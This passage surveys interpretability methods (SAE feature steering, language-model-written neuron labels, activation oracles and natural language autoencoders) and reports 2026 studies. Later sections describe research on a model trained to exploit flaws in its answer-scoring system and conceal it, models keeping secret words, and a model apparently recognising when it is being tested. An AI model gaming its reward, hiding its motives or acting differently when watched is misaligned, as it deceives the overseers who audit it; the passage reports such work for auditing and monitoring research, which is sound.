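Researchers also use SAE features to alter a model's behaviour, by adding a feature's direction to the activations or setting its amount to zero. They commonly choose a feature whose activity correlates with the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (October 2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this correlation does not reliably predict what changing the feature will do.

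Guo and colleagues give an example from Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, which assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". One statistical method ranked an SAE feature first for this kind of question, but setting that feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the feature ranked 23rd to zero raised the probability to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

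The problem arises because ordinary text shows only how activations vary together. Suppose two units always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not affect the output. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because the two units never differ. More generally, Guo and colleagues prove that if an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary in the data, the data alone cannot determine even the sign of its effect.

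Anyone with a copy of the model can instead calculate the slope of the output with respect to the activations, using one pass of backpropagation per text. In four language models, these slopes predicted the correct sign for 91–97% of the removals that had any effect, while linear probes were correct for only 17–35%. The probes did worse than coin tosses partly because they often predicted no change, which counted as wrong, when a feature was active only at earlier words that the probe didn't read. Slopes describe small changes, and they became inaccurate for most features when the researchers added five times the largest amount normally seen.

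Elazar and colleagues found this difference between information that can be read from a model's activations and information the model uses when they studied probes, and it remains with SAEs. An SAE feature's label describes when the feature is active, and testing how the feature affects the output requires a separate experiment.

### The most active features

Most evaluations of SAEs give every feature equal weight, although some features are far more active than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also from October, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and ranked the features in each by dominance, a feature's average share of the total activity. To test a feature's label, they gave a language model the label and three texts, and asked it to rank the texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

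The labels of the most dominant quarter of features gave the right order 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. Zhang and Wang describe this as hidden polysemanticity in the features that matter most. The difference is small, but consistent enough that it is probably not due to chance. It appeared in about two-thirds of the SAEs and was absent in two of the seven designs. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features, which tend to be more active, had better labels than unstable ones. They used a different test and divided up the features differently, so the two results don't directly conflict, but together they give little reason to think that the most active features are especially hard to interpret.

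The evidence on duplication is stronger. In a typical SAE, dominant features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates (other dictionary entries with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) as the average active feature. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "my" and "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample but only seven times together, so an interpreter would reasonably give them different labels.

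Their dictionary directions were similar, however, with a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the activations in a set of test sentences, both made the model more likely to continue with the word "aim", by almost the same amount. The two features therefore differ in what activates them but have similar effects on the model's output. Counting features by their effects rather than their labels might give one feature here instead of two.

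## Labels written by language models, 2023 to 2026

A single sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features. The dictionaries for Llama 3 8B have 131,000 each, and a person who labelled one feature every five minutes would need over five years of working days to finish one dictionary. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used language models to write the labels. At first the models followed the method people had used, looking at examples that activated a unit and suggesting a label. More recently, researchers have trained models to take an activation as input and describe it directly.

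### Explaining and simulating

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label the units of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. Their method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads short texts in which a unit was active, along with the activation at each word fragment, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the label and a set of texts, and predicts the unit's activation at each word fragment. Bills and colleagues call this simulating the unit.
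3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

They did this for all 307,200 units. OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but the vast majority scored poorly. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples to a label, then revised the label after seeing the unit's activations on them.

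Even a perfect score shows only that a label describes when a unit is active, not what the unit does. OpenAI gives the example of a unit that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or help count sentences, and the label "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

### A high score for a poor label

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually score a label on a few texts. Bills and colleagues used ten for each unit, five containing its highest activations and five drawn at random, a selection that can hide large errors.

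Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 for the names of months and 4 for the names of weekdays. In a collection of 1,000 short texts, 20 mention a month, 80 others mention a weekday, and the unit's activation is zero on the remaining 900. (The real score compares activations at every word fragment, but this example uses one number per text to simplify the arithmetic.) The five texts with the highest activations all mention months, so GPT-4 writes the label "names of months".

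The probability that none of the five random texts contains a weekday is 0.92⁵, or about 0.66. In that case the label predicts all ten activations perfectly and scores 1. If one random text contains a weekday and the other four produce no activation, the score is still 0.97. These scores are high even though the label covers only 20 of the 100 texts the unit responds to. Scoring the label on all 1,000 texts would still give a correlation of 0.78, because strong activations dominate the correlation.

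A label can also be too broad. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) consider a unit that activates on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the test can reveal this only if at least one of the five random texts mentions 2001. If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that the five include such a text is about 0.5%.

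The months label has perfect precision because the unit responds to everything the label covers. Its recall is only 20% because the label covers only that share of the unit's responses. The label "year 2000 and 2001" has perfect recall, but its precision is 50% if the test uses both years equally often.

Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall for 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL labels that scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences, then checked whether the unit responded. To measure recall, they searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the unit and checked whether the label covered them. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. The unit labelled "days of the week", for instance, responded to "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

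This test is strict because it counts any activation above zero as a response. But these were the best 0.6% of the labels, and someone using them to look for a concept would miss other responses from many units.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels predicted what units do, using the swaps described earlier for hidden variables. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If a group of units carries the year, copying their activations from that run into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. In most tasks, groups of units chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as random groups of the same size, though units chosen by labels about numbers had somewhat more. Units chosen by directly measuring their response to the relevant words had much more effect than either. The layer therefore contained suitable units, but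 the labels were a bad way to find them.

Vague wording is part of the problem. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". With a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether lasagne is included, and therefore whether a response to lasagne counts against the label.

### Cheaper scores for millions of features

In July 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with their own pipeline and an open model. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the pipeline. A language model reads short texts with the activating words marked and writes a label. A scoring model then answers simple questions instead of predicting an activation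 for every word fragment. The table shows four of the scores and their rank correlation with simulation across 600 features.

| Score | What the scoring model estimates | Correlation with simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature | 0.70 |
| Detection | Whether a text activates the feature at all | 0.44 |
| Embedding | How similar the label and the text are in meaning | 0.33 |
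| Surprisal | How much easier the text is to predict after reading the label | 0.20 |

A low correlation with simulation scores is not necessarily evidence against a new score, because simulation overlooks some things. Since the questions take little compute, Paulo and colleagues could test each feature on 100 texts that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. On such a test, the label "names of months" would match 20 of the 100 activating texts and none of the others. It would therefore classify 120 of the 200 texts correctly, an accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

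Showing the labelling model examples from the whole range of activation strengths also improved the labels. Labels based only on the top examples were better at rejecting texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of the weak activations. However, examples from the whole range sometimes led to labels too vague to be useful. With this pipeline, SAE features scored well above single units, which scored only slightly above the features of an SAE with random weights.

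Some features have no sensible label based on the inputs that activate them. EleutherAI found one that was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with nothing obvious in common, but raised the probability of "she" and "her" as the next word. Paulo and colleagues introduced an intervention score for features like this. They turn a feature up while the model writes, then measure how much this increases the probability that a scoring model assigns to the label after reading the text. In one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, many features whose input-based labels had scored badly could be labelled by their effects.

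All these methods require running the model over a large collection of text. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to write a label from a feature's dictionary direction alone. For features left out of training, their largest model's labels agreed with the existing ones about 51% of the time in an early layer and 25% in a late one. The existing labels came from top-activating examples, so where two labels disagreed, either could be wrong.

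### Models that answer questions about activations

Researchers can also train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues call such a model an activation oracle. It is usually a copy of the model under study with some additional training. Its prompt contains a question and a placeholder, and the researcher inserts the activation h at the placeholder. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gives the usual rule, which applies after the oracle's second layer:

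r → r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

Here r is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder. The rule scales h to the length of r and adds it to r.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. In LatentQA, a dataset by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, the answers come from an instruction that the model receives but the oracle does not see. In one example, a user asks the model to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The oracle receives activations from later in the conversation and learns to answer that the assistant engages the user with such paradoxes. In other training tasks, the oracle learns to answer yes-or-no classification questions or to predict the words just before or after the activation.

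An oracle is more flexible than a probe, which needs new training data for every variable. But it may guess a plausible answer from the question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several oracles at Anthropic and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by ten points. One oracle invented a reason involving memorable brand names when they asked it about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks. They trained the oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

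Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model with a secret can make the oracle worse at naming that secret. They trained copies of an open language model to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained oracles on the activations of these copies, expecting each oracle to specialize in its own copy's secret. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on copies with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on copies with the same secret.

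Probes could still read the word from the activations inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer. Perhaps the oracle learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training activation and so never helped in choosing between answers. The effect was weaker for copies that refused to give hints, whose secrets were harder for every oracle to name. Still, an auditor could not take an oracle's failure to mention something as evidence that the model does not represent it.

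### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main proposal, published in May 2026, needs no list of questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it describes each activation in English instead of a list of dictionary entries. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study:

1. The researcher runs text through the original model and records an activation h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
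2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 word fragments.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. The squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² trains both copies.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary backpropagation, but the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning because word choices are discrete and the error has no gradient with respect to them. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that gave a smaller error more likely.

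Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the NLA's error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Descriptions of a model's activations can point researchers to something they had not thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned the foreign language long before the answer began, as if the user were not a native English speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

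They also tested whether changing a description would change what the model did. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times, and the model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two results. Then they added it to the model's activation at the line break:

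h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Independent tests also suggest that the descriptions reflect directions in the activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used NLAs for four open models. They added and subtracted activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The descriptions of the result included the expected word, here "queen", 80–87% of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. None of these NLAs had been trained on combined activations.

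### Why the descriptions are in English

A description can give a low reconstruction error without being readable or true. It is a code between two networks that train together, much like the hidden units in the encoder problem, where each run produced its own code. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "French" for German text and "German" for French text, and the reconstructor switched them back. The error would be the same, but readers would be misled. Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score can detect a consistent relabelling of this kind.

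Two other parts of the training lead the verbalizer to write in English. Before the main training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. After this "warm start" alone, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations. During the main training, the researchers penalized the verbalizer for moving its word probabilities far from their values after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

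The warm start may influence what the descriptions claim as well as how they sound. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which researchers started an NLA with implausible claims. That NLA rebuilt activations nearly as well as a standard one, but judges found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is good evidence that these NLAs don't use a private code, but their descriptions could still be wrong.

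### Invented details

Many descriptions contain errors that anyone can find by checking the text. For the couplet, the NLA quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. False claims were usually related to the real subject, and claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were also more likely to be true. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

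Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims to test whether a claim's truth affected the reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The pattern was too noisy to verify single claims. They recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

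### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that even a perfect reconstruction would leave the most interesting claims in a description untested. In their example, the first part of a description says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second part says that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part alone may be enough for the reconstructor to produce the right activation. In that case, the reconstruction might be just as good with the second part deleted, or replaced by a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

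Words about a state's purpose can affect the reconstruction, but they improve the score when they move ĥ closer to h, whether or not they are true. Šekrst and Geld think the deletion experiment supports this view. A score that measured truth would penalize all false claims alike, but related false claims were more useful to the reconstructor than unrelated ones. The experiment covered only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

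The objection seems correct about the score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also supported each of their case studies with other evidence, such as the faulty training data and the change of rhyme. The dispute is mainly about how much that evidence shows.

Researchers dispute whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognizes that it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions indicated such awareness on 26% of the problems in a standard programming test, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic, the figure fell or stayed the same. When they pushed the model's activations toward or away from a direction associated with being tested, the figure rose or fell as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. But a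 state that represented artificial-sounding prompts, or the usual format of a test, would pass the same checks without being a belief about being tested.

An NLA's descriptions can reveal a model's hidden aim, though not reliably. In another experiment, Anthropic's researchers used a version of Claude that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. Because the motive had been trained in deliberately, they could check whether automated auditors identified it correctly. Auditors with an NLA did so in 12–15% of attempts without access to the training data. Auditors without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

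Denamganaï tested the descriptions more directly, using two open models much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6. A language model wrote a true account of each conversation and several false versions with one or two details changed. Another language model then had to pick out the true account. Scores were scaled so that 0% meant it did no better than with the wrong evidence and 100% meant it was always right. With the NLA's description as evidence, it scored 12% for one open model and about 25% for the other. With the conversation itself, it scored at least 92%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an account referred to, as Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict.

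The verbalizer may not cause all of this loss, because a single activation may not contain every detail of a conversation. Denamganaï therefore also tested a fact about the model's own processing. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, which showed whether the hint changed the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and a reader could recover little about its influence from them.

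Šekrst and Geld suggest adapting the rabbit experiment to test individual claims about a state's role. A researcher would rewrite only the claim being tested and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the two reconstructions were nearly the same, the reconstruction score would not support the claim. Otherwise, the researcher could add the difference between them to the model's activations and see whether the model's behaviour changed as the claim implied.

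Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already run a similar experiment. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's internal state, which made odd answers more common. The result depended on the sampling settings, and they could not reproduce it through the public version of the model. They interpret the shift as a change in what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added direction might work like an extra line in the prompt saying that even numbers lose points, so the experiment shows that the state affects the choice but not that the state is a belief.
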